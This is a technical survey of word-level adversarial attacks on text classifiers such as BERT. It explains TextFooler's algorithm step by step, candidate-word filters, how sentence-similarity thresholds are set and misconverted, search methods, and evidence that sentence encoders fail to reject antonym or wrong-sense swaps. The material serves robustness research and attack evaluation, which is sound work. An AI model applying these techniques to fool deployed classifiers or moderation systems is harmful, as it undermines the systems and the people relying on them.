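The lowest score, 0.433, means that other forms of a word tend to lie closer to it than its real synonyms do. This is unsurprising, since "recommend" and "recommends" share a meaning and appear in similar contexts. But it means a strict cut-off can remove synonyms while keeping other forms of the same word. Suppose the similarity to "recommend" were 0.95 for "recommends", 0.75 for "commend" and 0.7 for "urge". A cut-off of 0.5 would admit all three, and a cut-off of 0.9 would leave only "recommends". "I highly recommends it" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar, and a part-of-speech check that treats all verbs alike would allow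 it.

The same thing happened in practice with TextFooler-Adj, a stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues that raises the word cut-off to 0.9. In its attack on the AG News classifier, other forms of the original word rose from 5.0% to 43.2% of replacements. One rewrite changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed", errors that its grammar checker evidently missed. TextFooler-Adj also has a much stricter sentence-similarity limit, so the word cut-off may not account for the whole increase.

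The stricter limits removed many unrelated words. The share of swapped words in the "others" class fell from 90.9% to 42.9%, and the share that were matched-sense synonyms rose from 0.8% to 4.3%. But the limits also removed most of the good replacements. The total number of swapped words fell from 49,510 to 1,227, and the number of matched-sense synonyms among them fell from 399 to 53.

Chiang and Lee did not run the precision-recall test on the "others" class, although it makes up about nine-tenths of the counter-fitted candidates. The random words in the test are a poor substitute, because the words in that class were selected for having vectors close to the original word's.

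### How much depends on WordNet?

The audit uses WordNet to decide what counts as a synonym. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that WordNet may contain occasional errors, and that even a synonym with the right sense may not suit the words around it. For example, "I highly commend it" sounds stiff in a film review. The audit still counts such synonyms as valid, so in this respect it overstates how many of the attacks' replacements are acceptable.

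The test is harsh in another respect, because it rejects some good replacements. Chiang and Lee regard being a WordNet synonym as a minimum requirement because a word outside the set is even less likely to preserve the meaning. That may be true on average, but there are exceptions. Reconstruction produced "announces" as a replacement for "sets" in the headline about the launch date. The two words are not synonyms in general, yet "Second Private Team Announces Launch Date" would serve a news reader almost as well. WordNet's sets are also small. If a word has only one synonym in the relevant sense, as "recommend" does in the film review, at least 29 of 30 candidates count as failures, however good they are.

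The NLTK program determines which synonyms count as matched-sense and which as wrong-sense. If it picks the wrong sense of a word, it will label a faithful synonym as wrong-sense, and it can also make the opposite mistake. Chiang and Lee do not report how accurate it was on these news items. When a word has many senses, the program has many wrong ones to pick from, so its errors could easily inflate the 75.4%. They affect the results less for the other three sources, where synonyms of all senses together average only 0.44 to 1.23 candidates out of 30.

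The "others" class matters more for those sources, but no human judges assessed it. Chiang and Lee printed sample lists for readers to inspect. The lists are persuasive, since nobody would accept "chore" or "planet" for "team", but they don't show what share of the class a reader would reject. The claim that few of the candidates are WordNet synonyms is therefore well supported, while the stronger claim that nearly all of them are invalid rests on a plausible assumption and some examples.

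The audit covers only English. Its main figures come from one classifier and one news collection, but the appendix also reports that 0.9% and 1.4% of TextFooler's replacements in two collections of film reviews were matched-sense synonyms.

### Why not use shorter lists?

Both language models and word vectors rank their candidates, so an attack could keep only the best few. Alzantot and colleagues used 8 neighbours, while TextFooler uses 50. A shorter list should contain fewer unrelated words, but it also gives the attack fewer chances to find one that fools the classifier. Chiang and Lee say that researchers seldom shorten the list to exclude invalid candidates because doing so often lowers the attack success rate, and they cite Li and colleagues' results in support. Jin and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the similarity cut-off. They chose 50 neighbours and a cut-off of 0.7 by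 experiment, to balance varied candidates against preserved meaning.

With word vectors, shortening the candidate list or raising the similarity cut-off has the side effect of favoring other forms of the original word, because these are often the closest to it.

Better candidates can partly make up for a shorter list. Wang and colleagues' LLM-Attack gives a large language model the whole sentence and requests 15 synonyms that would preserve its meaning and grammar. Under the same constraints, LLM-Attack fooled a BERT classifier on 53.7% of IMDB film reviews and BAE on 36.4%, but TextFooler, with its counter-fitted neighbours, still reached 76.0%. Designers competing on success rate therefore have an incentive to keep a long, loose list and rely on the limit on the distance between whole texts to reject bad candidates. Sentence encoders did poorly at this task when Chiang and Lee tested them.

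## How is the distance between two texts measured and limited?

Text attacks usually limit the distance between two texts by limiting the angle between their sentence embeddings. Published limits are hard to compare because papers use different scales for the angle. The same number may also apply to a whole review in one attack and to only 15 words of it in another.

### Three ways to express an angle

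If we divide each embedding by its length, we get two vectors of length 1, h for the original and h̃ for the rewrite. Their cosine similarity is then hᵀh̃, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. Raina and Gales write the corresponding cosine distance as

G(x, x̃) = 1 − hᵀh̃.

Angular similarity uses the angle itself and equals 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians. Since θ is at most π, dividing by π keeps the result between 0 and 1.

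For example, let h be (1, 0) and h̃ be (0.878, 0.479). The angle between them is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

| Measure | Formula | Value when θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | cos θ | 0.878 |
| Cosine distance | 1 − cos θ | 0.122 |
| Angular similarity | 1 − θ/π | 0.841 |

All three measures rank rewrites in the same order, from closest to furthest, so an attack can switch between them without changing which rewrites it accepts, provided it also converts the threshold. TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class*, the code that performs this check, also offers squared straight-line distance. For vectors of length 1, this is twice the cosine distance, so it gives the same order.

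The conversion between cosine and angular similarity is easy to forget because the two scales nearly agree at around 0.8. They differ more for stricter limits. For example, an angle of 0.2 radians has a cosine similarity of 0.980 but an angular similarity of 0.936. At small angles the cosine distance is roughly θ²/2, so halving the angle cuts the distance to about a quarter, and strict limits on cosine similarity all lie close to 1.

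### How encoders learn which texts belong together

An encoder's training determines which texts it places close together. USE trains one encoder on several tasks, including predicting the sentences around a sentence, matching messages with replies and classifying entailment pairs. Sentence-BERT encoders adapt BERT to produce sentence embeddings. TextAttack's default one was trained on entailment data and then on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Training on these ratings adjusts the encoder so that the cosine for each pair moves closer to the human rating.

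Some of these tasks reward an encoder for recognising that two texts are related, such as a message and its reply, though such pairs rarely mean the same thing. Even on the STS benchmark, encoders match human ratings imperfectly. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 for USE and 0.865 for a version of BERT fine-tuned on similarity, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Squared, these figures mean that USE's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the ratings and BERT's for about 75%.

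Word-level attacks also produce sentence pairs that share most of their words. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders are not trained to tell such sentences apart. A high cosine similarity may therefore reflect shared words more than shared meaning, and only tests on actual rewrites can show how often this happens.

### Published limits

The table compares the settings of six attacks, two of which, CLARE and A2T, are introduced here. CLARE uses a masked language model to replace words, insert new ones and merge neighbouring ones. A2T generates training examples that make a model more robust. The settings for both come from their TextAttack "recipes", which is TextAttack's name for its reconstructions of published attacks. Adjusted TextFooler is the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, who used human ratings to help set its limits. Its settings come from Chiang and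 Lee's list.

| Attack | Encoder | Minimum similarity | Largest angle (radians) | Text encoded | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | USE | 0.841 angular | 0.50 | 15 words | Previous step (TextAttack) or original (Chiang and Lee) |
| Adjusted TextFooler | USE | 0.98 cosine | 0.20 | 15 words | Original |
| BAE | USE | 0.936 cosine | 0.36 | 15 words | Original (TextAttack) or previous step (Chiang and Lee) |
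| BERT-Attack | USE | 0.2 cosine | 1.37 | Whole text | Original |
| CLARE | USE | 0.7 cosine | 0.80 | 15 words | Original |
| A2T | DistilBERT | 0.9 cosine | 0.45 | Whole text (TextAttack) or 15 words (Chiang and Lee) | Original |

TextAttack's developers chose the limit of 0.2 for BERT-Attack. In correspondence with them, Li and colleagues gave ranges that depend on the dataset, from 0.4 to 0.7 for collections such as IMDB and from 0 to 0.2 for MNLI, an entailment collection. The developers fixed one value because a real attacker couldn't work out the right threshold from the training data. A cosine of 0.2 allows angles of up to 78 degrees, close to a right angle, so this limit probably excludes very little.

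A2T's limit of 0.9 isn't directly comparable with the USE limits, even though both use cosine similarity. Morris points out that similarity models can produce scores on different scales, so the same number may be strict for one model and lenient for another. A2T uses a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on the STS benchmark.

### The missing π

Morris gives TextFooler's USE threshold as 0.5 and Chiang and Lee list it as 0.878, but both numbers describe the same limit. According to a comment in TextAttack's recipe, TextFooler's developers forgot to divide θ, the angle between the two embeddings, by π, so the original code calculates similarity as 1 − θ. The code accepts a rewrite if this value is at least 0.5, so the angle can be at most 0.5 radians. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.878 and to an angular similarity of 0.841, the value in the recipe.

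TextFooler's threshold of 0.5 limits the angle between the two embeddings to 29 degrees. It would be much looser if the 0.5 were a cosine, which would allow 60 degrees, or an angular similarity, which would allow 90. The limit is equivalent to a minimum cosine of about 0.88. That is numerically stricter than the minimum cosine of 0.8 in TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with synonym swaps, although Morris describes TextFooler's 0.5 as the lower of the two.

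The corrected figure of 0.84 can also cause confusion. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences against word-level attacks and required a minimum similarity of 0.84, citing TextFooler. It calls this a cosine similarity, but 0.84 is TextFooler's limit in angular form. As a cosine, it would allow angles of up to 0.57 radians instead of 0.5.

BAE has a similar problem, with more versions of the limit. Garg and Ramakrishnan's paper specifies a cosine of at least 0.8. According to TextAttack's recipe, BAE's code builds on TextFooler's, so the recipe corrects for the missing π. If the code requires 1 − θ to be at least 0.8, the angle θ can be at most 0.2 radians, which corresponds to an angular similarity of at least 1 − 0.2/π, or 0.936. But the recipe applies this angular similarity as a limit on the cosine.

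| Version of BAE's limit | Largest angle (radians) | Equivalent cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's wording, cosine of at least 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| The original code, if it omits π as TextFooler's does | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| TextAttack's recipe, cosine of at least 0.936 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

Chiang and Lee also list 0.936 as a cosine. The slip may have come from TextAttack's defaults. Its *universal sentence encoder class* uses angular similarity by default, for which 0.936 would have been correct, but the BAE recipe overrides this with the cosine. The recipe therefore allows an angle nearly twice as large as BAE's original code seems to. If the recipe's description of that code is right, BAE was originally about as strict on each step as the adjusted TextFooler, whose cosine limit is also 0.98.

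### Whole texts and windows

TextFooler, BAE and CLARE compare short extracts instead of whole texts. In TextAttack's versions, the check takes a 15-word window around the word that the attack has just changed, normally with seven words on each side. It encodes this window and the matching one from the earlier text, then compares the two embeddings.

Morris explains that the window is used because a single swap changes a longer text's embedding less. If an embedding were the average of a text's word vectors, swapping one word would move the embedding of a 15-word extract about 14 times as far as that of a 215-word review. The extract's cosine distance would be about 200 times as large, because cosine distance grows with the square of a small angle. Real encoders are more complicated, but Chiang and Lee also measured higher cosine similarities for whole texts than for windows.

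A limit on whole-text similarity is stricter for short texts than for long ones. An attack might replace many words in a long review before the similarity fell below 0.9, while a single swap might be enough in a short sentence. Measuring similarity within a fixed window makes the limit more consistent across texts of different lengths.

Windows have drawbacks too. They often start and end mid-sentence, while USE was trained on full inputs. Morris encoded whole texts in his own experiments for this reason. A window also misses changes elsewhere in the text. If an attack leaves at least seven unchanged words between its swaps, each window contains only one of them. A 215-word review has room for about two dozen such swaps, and the check would not measure their combined effect.

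In TextAttack's recipes for TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, texts with fewer than 15 words skip the sentence-embedding check because TextAttack gives them a similarity of 1. The check would therefore not stop an attack from changing the five-word text "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Awful performance by the actor". TextFooler would still apply its cut-off on word similarity, which is good at excluding known antonyms, but BAE would have only its part-of-speech filter, which this swap passes. The original BAE code does check short texts, but with a threshold of 0.1, which one of its authors said accepts the new text almost always. Very short texts are common enough for this to matter. Morris mentions some in SST-2, a widely used collection of phrases from film reviews.

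### Comparing with the original or the previous step

Most word-level attacks change one word at a time. After each swap, an attack can compare the new text with either the original or the version just before the swap. Comparing with the original limits how much the encoded text can change in total, while comparing with the previous version limits only the change from each swap.

If each step only has to stay close to the previous one, a text can drift far from the original. For example, a minimum cosine of 0.936 allows an angle of about 0.36 radians per step. In the worst case the angles add up, so five steps could move the embedding about 1.8 radians from the original, which is more than a right angle. The cosine with the original would then be about −0.22, even though every step passed the check. At TextFooler's limit of 0.5 radians, four steps could pass a right angle.

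The worst case requires every step to push the embedding in the same direction, which is unlikely. If each step instead moves at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, and after five steps the cosine with the original is 0.936⁵, or about 0.72. That is still far below 0.936, so a comparison with the original would have rejected the text.

These calculations assume that the attack encodes the same stretch of text each time. With a 15-word window, comparing the new text with the previous version instead of the original makes a difference only if there was an earlier swap within seven words of the new one. Such close swaps are common in TextFooler's attacks on news items. Chiang and Lee report that TextFooler changed about 9 of the 39 words in an average AG News item, so a typical window would contain three or four changes. The ban on changing the same word twice doesn't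 prevent this kind of drift.

Sources disagree about which text TextFooler and BAE compare each new text with. One of BAE's authors told TextAttack's developers that BAE's code compares it with the text just before it, and that BAE kept most of TextFooler's specifications, including this one. That supports TextAttack's account of TextFooler, which also says the comparison is with the previous text, over Chiang and Lee's. For BAE, Chiang and Lee's entry matches BAE's own code, while TextAttack's recipe compares with the original text, a change that the same correspondence suggests. The author noted that this change would be simple for replacements but harder for BAE's other mode, which inserts words. An insertion shifts the later words by one position, so the same position in the two texts no longer holds the same word.

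### Other distances

Some attacks measure distance by counting edits instead of using a sentence encoder. Levenshtein distance suits attacks that add misspellings, while word-level attacks more often limit the number of changed words. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, allow at most m replacements, each of which can be a word or a whole sentence. The defence comparison by Li and colleagues limits the share of changed words to 30% for AG News and 10% for IMDB. At the average text lengths they report, this allows about 13 changes in a news item and 21 in a film review.

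Edit counts are exact and quick to compute, but a replacement that preserves the meaning counts the same as one that damages it. Overlap scores from machine translation, such as BLEU, have a similar weakness because they measure how many short word sequences two texts share. Morris and colleagues say that such scores take little computation but match human judgements of similarity less well than sentence encoders do.

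Word Mover's Distance accounts for how similar individual words are. It treats each text as a set of points, one per word vector, and finds the smallest total distance that the points of one text must travel to reach those of the other. If "spotless" is closer to "perfect" than "awful" is, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" produces a smaller distance. But each word usually carries an equal share of the text's weight, so when one word in a text of n words is replaced, the distance between the two versions is at most the distance between the two words divided by n. With this measure too, a single swap therefore counts for less in a longer text.

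BERTScore also compares texts word by word, but its vectors depend on context, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences. TextAttack's BERTScore constraint matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and combines the similarities into a score. BERTScore tends to give lower scores than USE, so an attack that switches between them needs a new threshold. Morris estimates that a USE threshold of 0.8 might correspond to a BERTScore threshold of around 0.5.

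Attacks can also use the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. Morris's own attack uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word. It rejects a replacement if its log-probability is more than 2.0 below the original word's. With natural logarithms, the replacement can be up to about seven times less likely than the original. This mainly checks grammar and fluency. Like masked prediction, it can let through an antonym that fits the sentence, so Morris combines it with a separate limit on similarity.

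## How do the two stages work together in a complete attack?

TextFooler shows how the two stages fit together because it combines a stop-word list, a list of candidate replacements, a part-of-speech check and a limit on sentence similarity. It uses only the label and confidence score that the victim model returns for each submitted text, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

### The TextFooler algorithm

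Jin and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and query the victim model. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct label. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability.
2. Sort the words by importance and remove the stop words.
3. Take the most important remaining word and find the 50 words with the nearest vectors.
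4. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard those that leave the sentence similarity below the threshold.
6. Query the victim model on the texts that are left.
7. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original text and stop.
8. Otherwise, keep the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability, provided this is lower than before. Then return to step 3 with the next word. If no words remain, the attack has failed.

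Steps 2 to 4 apply the restrictions that define the allowed set A, and step 5 applies the distance proxy G. In the TextFooler paper's pseudocode, step 5 compares each new text with the current, partly rewritten one, but its prose describes a comparison with the original. This may be why later accounts of TextFooler disagree about which comparison it makes.

Jin and colleagues tested the importance ranking by choosing words at random instead, while changing the same share of words. This made the attack much weaker. On MR, a collection of short film reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found smaller effects in *Searching for a Search Method*. In their attack on Yelp reviews with WordNet candidates, ranking by deletion succeeded 54.3% of the time and random order 53.9%. With candidates from HowNet, another lexical database,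 the rates were 91.9% and 72.3%. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through all the words if necessary. This probably explains much of the difference, because an attack that starts with unimportant words can still succeed if it is allowed to keep changing more.

### An invented example

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" positive with probability 0.80. This example and its numbers are invented.

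If the attack ignores capital letters, five of the nine words are stop words: "the" and "is", twice each, and "but". Suppose that the neighbour search and the part-of-speech check leave 5 candidates for "plot", 4 for "dull", 6 for "acting" and 3 for "superb". Each of these four words can also stay as it is, so there are 6 × 5 × 7 × 4 = 840 combinations. One of these is the original sentence, leaving 839 allowed rewrites. With 50 candidates for each of the four words, there would be about 6.8 million.

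TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.30 and changes the label, so its importance is (0.80 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.20) = 1.00. Deleting "acting" lowers the probability to 0.70, for an importance of 0.10, and deleting "plot" lowers it to 0.76, for an importance of 0.04. Deleting "dull" raises it to 0.93, for an importance of −0.13, so "dull" ranks last.

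In this example, the rewritten sentence must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.88 with the original. The example follows the paper's description because TextAttack's version would skip this check for such a short text. The table shows what happens to the candidates for "superb" and then for "acting".

| Word | Candidate | Similarity | Distance check | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
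| superb | splendid | 0.96 | Accepted | 0.71 |
| superb | sumptuous | 0.93 | Accepted | 0.58 |
| superb | extravagant | 0.83 | Rejected | Not queried |
| acting | performance | 0.92 | Accepted | 0.54 |
| acting | performing | 0.91 | Accepted | 0.57 |
| acting | portrayal | 0.90 | Accepted | 0.46 |
| acting | playing | 0.89 | Accepted | 0.41 |
| acting | theatre | 0.84 | Rejected | Not queried |
| acting | behaviour | 0.80 | Rejected | Not queried |

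Neither accepted candidate for "superb" changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "sumptuous", which lowers the probability more, even though "splendid" is closer to the original. It then tries replacements for "acting" in the text that already contains "sumptuous". Two of the resulting texts bring the probability below 0.5, and TextFooler returns the more similar one, "The plot is dull but the portrayal is sumptuous".

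The attack has examined nine of the 839 rewrites. It has queried the classifier 16 times: once for the original sentence, nine times for the deletions and six times for the accepted candidates. It never tried to change "plot" or "dull".

### When the distance check runs

TextFooler checks the distance from the original for every candidate at every word it tries to change, rather than waiting until it has a finished rewrite from the allowed set.

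TextAttack does the same in every attack it rebuilds. Whenever the search method needs new candidates, TextAttack uses the pre-transformation restrictions to select positions and then generates replacements there. It applies the other constraints in turn, and only texts that pass them all reach the search method.

When the distance check runs can determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose "extravagant" would have lowered the probability of "positive" to 0.31. If the check ran only at the end, the search would stop at "extravagant" because the label had changed. The check would then reject the rewrite because its similarity is only 0.83, and the attack would fail. The search would never reach the acceptable rewrite with "portrayal" and "sumptuous".

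Jin and colleagues show with examples how the check changes word choice. In a review that compares a film to "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. In another review, "expressive" became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. The second rewrite still wasn't fluent with the check on, because the check also allowed "faces" to become "face" before "are".

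BERT-Attack, as Li and colleagues describe it, is an exception because it runs no sentence encoder while generating a rewrite. They instead filter out the less similar examples afterward, using a similarity threshold. They say that running no encoder is one reason the attack is fast. It took 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler. But because the search doesn't check sentence similarity, it can stop at a rewrite that the filter then rejects, as in the example with "extravagant". TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack checks similarity during the search.

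### What the order of the checks changes

An acceptable rewrite must belong to the allowed set and lie within the distance threshold. The order in which an attack checks these two conditions does not change which rewrites are acceptable. In the example, "extravagant" fails whether the part-of-speech check runs before or after the distance check. Yoo and colleagues define an attack's search space as all the rewrites that satisfy every constraint. Similarly, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) counts an attack as successful only if its rewrite meets all the constraints.

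The order does affect how much computation and how many queries the attack needs. Comparing parts of speech takes little computation, while a sentence encoder has to process every text it compares. If the part-of-speech check removes 30 of 50 candidates, running it first leaves the encoder 20 texts to process instead of 50. Queries to the victim model may be the scarcest resource, since a real attacker may have to pay for them or limit them to avoid attracting attention. TextFooler's pseudocode therefore puts them last.

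TextFooler wastes some queries, however, because it measures the importance of stop words before removing them. In the example, five of the nine deletion queries are for stop words. TextAttack applies its pre-transformation restrictions before the ranking, so it would need only four. It also stores the results of earlier checks and queries in case the same text comes up again. Morris and colleagues report that this storage alone made the attack by Alzantot and colleagues five times faster.

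A check that reduces the number of queries at each word can still increase the total. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's distance check, the average number of queries per MR review fell from 166 to 131. The attack also changed fewer words, presumably because it had more candidates and found a successful one sooner.

The order of the checks leaves the acceptable set unchanged only if each check is a fixed yes-or-no test of a single rewrite. Several common features of attacks break this condition:

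- **Limits on list length.** TextFooler takes the 50 nearest words and then removes those with the wrong part of speech, which might leave 20. If it checked the part of speech first, it could keep the 50 nearest words that pass. The choice of limit matters too. *Lost In Translation* (2023) lists a limit of 40 for TextFooler, which gives a smaller allowed set.
- **Comparison with the previous text.** If each new text only has to be close to the one before it, a rewrite may be reachable by making the same swaps in one order but not in another.
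- **Candidates that depend on earlier swaps.** Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE masks a word in the partly rewritten text, so changing "superb" may alter what BERT suggests for "acting". BAE's allowed set is therefore not fixed in advance. BERT-Attack avoids this by generating all its candidates from a single run of BERT on the original.

Even with fixed tests, an attack that changes one word at a time can miss acceptable rewrites, because every intermediate text must also pass. For example, "Good films thrill audiences" and "Good cinema thrills audiences" are both grammatical, but getting from the first to the second one word at a time means going through either "Good cinema thrill audiences" or "Good films thrills audiences". A strict grammar checker would reject both of these, so the attack could never reach "Good cinema thrills audiences".

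Some attacks have produced rewrites without checking them. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation include a step called crossover, which combines parts of two rewrites into a new one. The new rewrite may fail a check that both earlier ones passed, for example because it contains more changes than either. Yoo and colleagues found that the original implementations of two such attacks did not check the results of crossover, and they added these checks to their own versions.

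### Different searches of the same set

A greedy search commits to one choice at each word. In the example, TextFooler dropped "splendid" after one comparison and never tried it with any other change. More thorough methods keep several rewrites at once. Beam search, for instance, tries changes at every position and keeps the best few texts at each step.

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods for attacking a BERT classifier on 1,000 Yelp reviews. In the results below, every method used WordNet synonyms, a part-of-speech check and a limit on USE similarity, so only the search differed.

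| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, trying every position at each step | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search keeping eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 74.9% | 28,971 |

For at least a fifth of the reviews, particle swarm optimisation found an acceptable rewrite that the ranked greedy search missed. So when TextFooler fails, it means there was no successful rewrite within the distance limit on the path it followed, but there may be one elsewhere in the allowed set.

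A ranked greedy search is still often a sensible choice because it needs fewer queries. If a text has W words with up to T candidates each, its query count grows in proportion to W × T. If the search instead tries every position again after each swap, the count grows in proportion to W² × T, which becomes large for long reviews.

### How attacks divide the work

Attacks differ in how much they rely on the candidate list and on the distance check. The table describes each attack as its developers published it, except for PWWS, where it follows Morris and colleagues' summary.

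| Attack | Source of candidates | Other filters on candidates | Sentence-distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | None |
| TextFooler | Nearest word vectors | Word similarity and part of speech | At every word |
| BAE | Masked-word prediction | Part of speech, for replacements only | At every word |
| BERT-Attack | Prediction with the word visible | Stop words, plus antonyms for sentiment tasks | As a filter on examples |

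PWWS relies almost entirely on its synonym list. This gives it some protection against antonyms, since WordNet does not list "bad" as a synonym of "good". But PWWS does not filter out synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. It also does not measure the combined effect of its changes or limit their number, so shifts in meaning can accumulate.

The main risk with BAE is that the sentence encoder will miss a change in meaning. If BERT predicts "bad" as a replacement for "good", the swap passes the part-of-speech filter, and only the sentence-similarity check can reject it.

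Some modes of BAE also insert words, and the part-of-speech filter doesn't apply to these insertions. If BAE tried to insert "hardly" before "superb", only the encoder could block the change. Garg and Ramakrishnan report that insertion-only rewrites had the highest average USE similarity of all their attack modes, which they attribute to every original word remaining in the same order. But one inserted word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that an insertion preserved it.

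BERT-Attack also takes its candidates from a language model, but it relies less on the encoder and more on giving BERT the original word as input and capping the share of changed words.

This approach can change a sentence's meaning. In one of the BERT-Attack paper's own examples, the attack changed the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", a stronger claim. It could replace "some", which is on NLTK's stop word list, because it bars stop words only as replacements, and "many" is not on the list.

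Some bad replacements pass all of TextFooler's safeguards in both stages. Jin and colleagues report that "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is related to another sense of "show", and both words are verbs. They also warn that a replacement can change the correct label in entailment tasks. A premise that mentions a running kid entails "a kid is running", but if "girl" replaces "kid" in that hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral.

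A second safeguard helps most when it catches errors that the first one misses. Word vectors and sentence encoders both learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, so they probably miss some of the same errors. If "kid" and "girl" occur in similar sentences, their word vectors are likely to be close, and so are the embeddings of two sentences that differ only in which of these words they use.

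## Does a small embedding distance mean that the meaning is preserved?

The limit on embedding distance is supposed to reject the bad replacements that candidate lists allow. Chiang and Lee tested whether it does by putting good and bad replacements into news items and measuring the similarity of the results to the originals with USE, the usual sentence encoder.

### Synonyms, antonyms and random words

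Chiang and Lee started with the AG News items that TextFooler had attacked, and replaced only words that TextFooler had changed. For each item, they put these words in random order, then replaced the first one, the first two, and so on up to ten. Each version used only one type of replacement: matched-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the same word, random common words or random rare words. The common words ranked roughly 50th to 550th by frequency in the training data, which leaves out most stop words. After each replacement, they compared the new text with the original in the 15-word window that TextFooler uses.

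The average cosine similarity fell as more words changed, but it depended surprisingly little on whether the changes preserved the meaning:

- Other forms of the original word scored highest.
- Wrong-sense synonyms scored about the same as matched-sense ones.
- Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.
- Random common words scored lower, but their average stayed roughly above 0.80.

The evidence against USE is stronger for antonyms and wrong-sense synonyms than for random words. Texts with random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, which is below TextFooler's minimum of 0.878, so TextFooler's check would reject at least some of them. CLARE's limit of 0.7 would let most of them through.

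Chiang and Lee repeated the test with other encoders. Versions of DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa fine-tuned on the STS benchmark's human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, though the DistilBERT version still struggled to separate the two kinds of synonym. Two stronger general-purpose encoders did no better than USE, though one of them, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, was trained on a billion pairs of texts. Yet Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the DistilBERT version as deprecated for its low-quality embeddings. An encoder's general reputation may therefore be a poor guide to how well it limits attacks.

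The weakness on antonyms matters more with some candidate lists than with others. None of the 49,510 replacements TextFooler made when attacking the AG News classifier was a WordNet antonym, because counter-fitting had already moved antonyms apart in the embedding space. BAE, which takes its candidates from a masked language model, used eight antonyms among 2,380 replacements. That is still a small share, but some damaging changes, such as "silly" to "wonderful", are not WordNet antonyms.

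Words that are not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original are probably the bigger problem. They made up about nine-tenths of the replacements in both attacks, and all of them had passed the attack's own similarity check. Chiang and Lee's experiment didn't test them as a separate type. The random words it tested come closest to this type, but they are probably easier to reject, because an attack chooses candidates that are near the original word or fit the sentence.

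### Why a threshold cannot separate them

Chiang and Lee also plotted the full spread of scores after one replacement and after eight, because individual scores can separate cleanly even when their averages are close. The spreads for the different types overlapped heavily.

Suppose, for illustration, that synonym swaps have an average similarity of 0.95 and antonym swaps 0.94, and that the scores of each type follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The scores then overlap so much that no similarity threshold can reliably separate the two types.

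| Minimum similarity | Synonym swaps accepted | Antonym swaps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.97 | 16% | 7% |

A lenient limit accepts nearly every swap, while a limit strict enough to reject most antonyms also rejects most synonyms. Even the best compromise, a limit of 0.945, accepts about 40% of the antonym swaps and rejects about 40% of the synonym swaps.

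The share of bad candidates among those accepted rises when bad candidates outnumber good ones, as they do in most candidate lists. With 100 good candidates and 900 bad ones, a very strict limit of 0.97 would accept about 16 good ones and 60 bad ones, so nearly four-fifths of the accepted candidates would be bad.

Some of the overlap probably comes from differences between the texts. Replacing the main verb of a sentence may move its embedding further than replacing a minor adjective, whatever the replacement. An encoder might therefore rank the candidates for one position better than the pooled scores suggest. But published attacks apply the same limit at every position, so the pooled scores are the right basis for judging it.

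### When the victim model is right

Morris gives an example of a wrongly accepted rewrite from SNLI, a collection of entailment pairs. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the hypothesis is "Two men are sitting down". A classifier labels the pair an entailment with 99.8% confidence. The rewrite changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier now labels the pair a contradiction with 99.9% confidence.

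The new label is correct, because the hypothesis now describes different people in a different posture. But the USE similarity between the two hypotheses is 0.93, well above TextFooler's limit. An attack that applied this limit to the whole hypothesis would count the changed label as a failure of the classifier.

Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, meaning a rewrite that changes the meaning but that the similarity model wrongly accepts. The definition does not depend on the victim model's output. In a first-order adversarial example, the similarity model correctly accepts the rewrite and the victim model misclassifies it. An attack's log looks the same in both cases, with a changed label and a similarity above the required minimum.

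The problem arises only when a learned model scores the rewrites, because its score can be wrong. An attack that limits the number of altered characters can also change the meaning, but those characters can be counted exactly.

### Attacking the similarity model

Morris attacked the similarity models directly to measure how easily second-order examples arise. His attack replaces words with their WordNet antonyms, and it succeeds if it changes at least three words while the text's similarity to the original stays at or above the threshold. He reasons that this many antonyms almost certainly change the text's meaning. As is usual, the attack can't change stop words, premises or words it has already changed. It also uses GPT-2 to reject antonyms that are unlikely in context.

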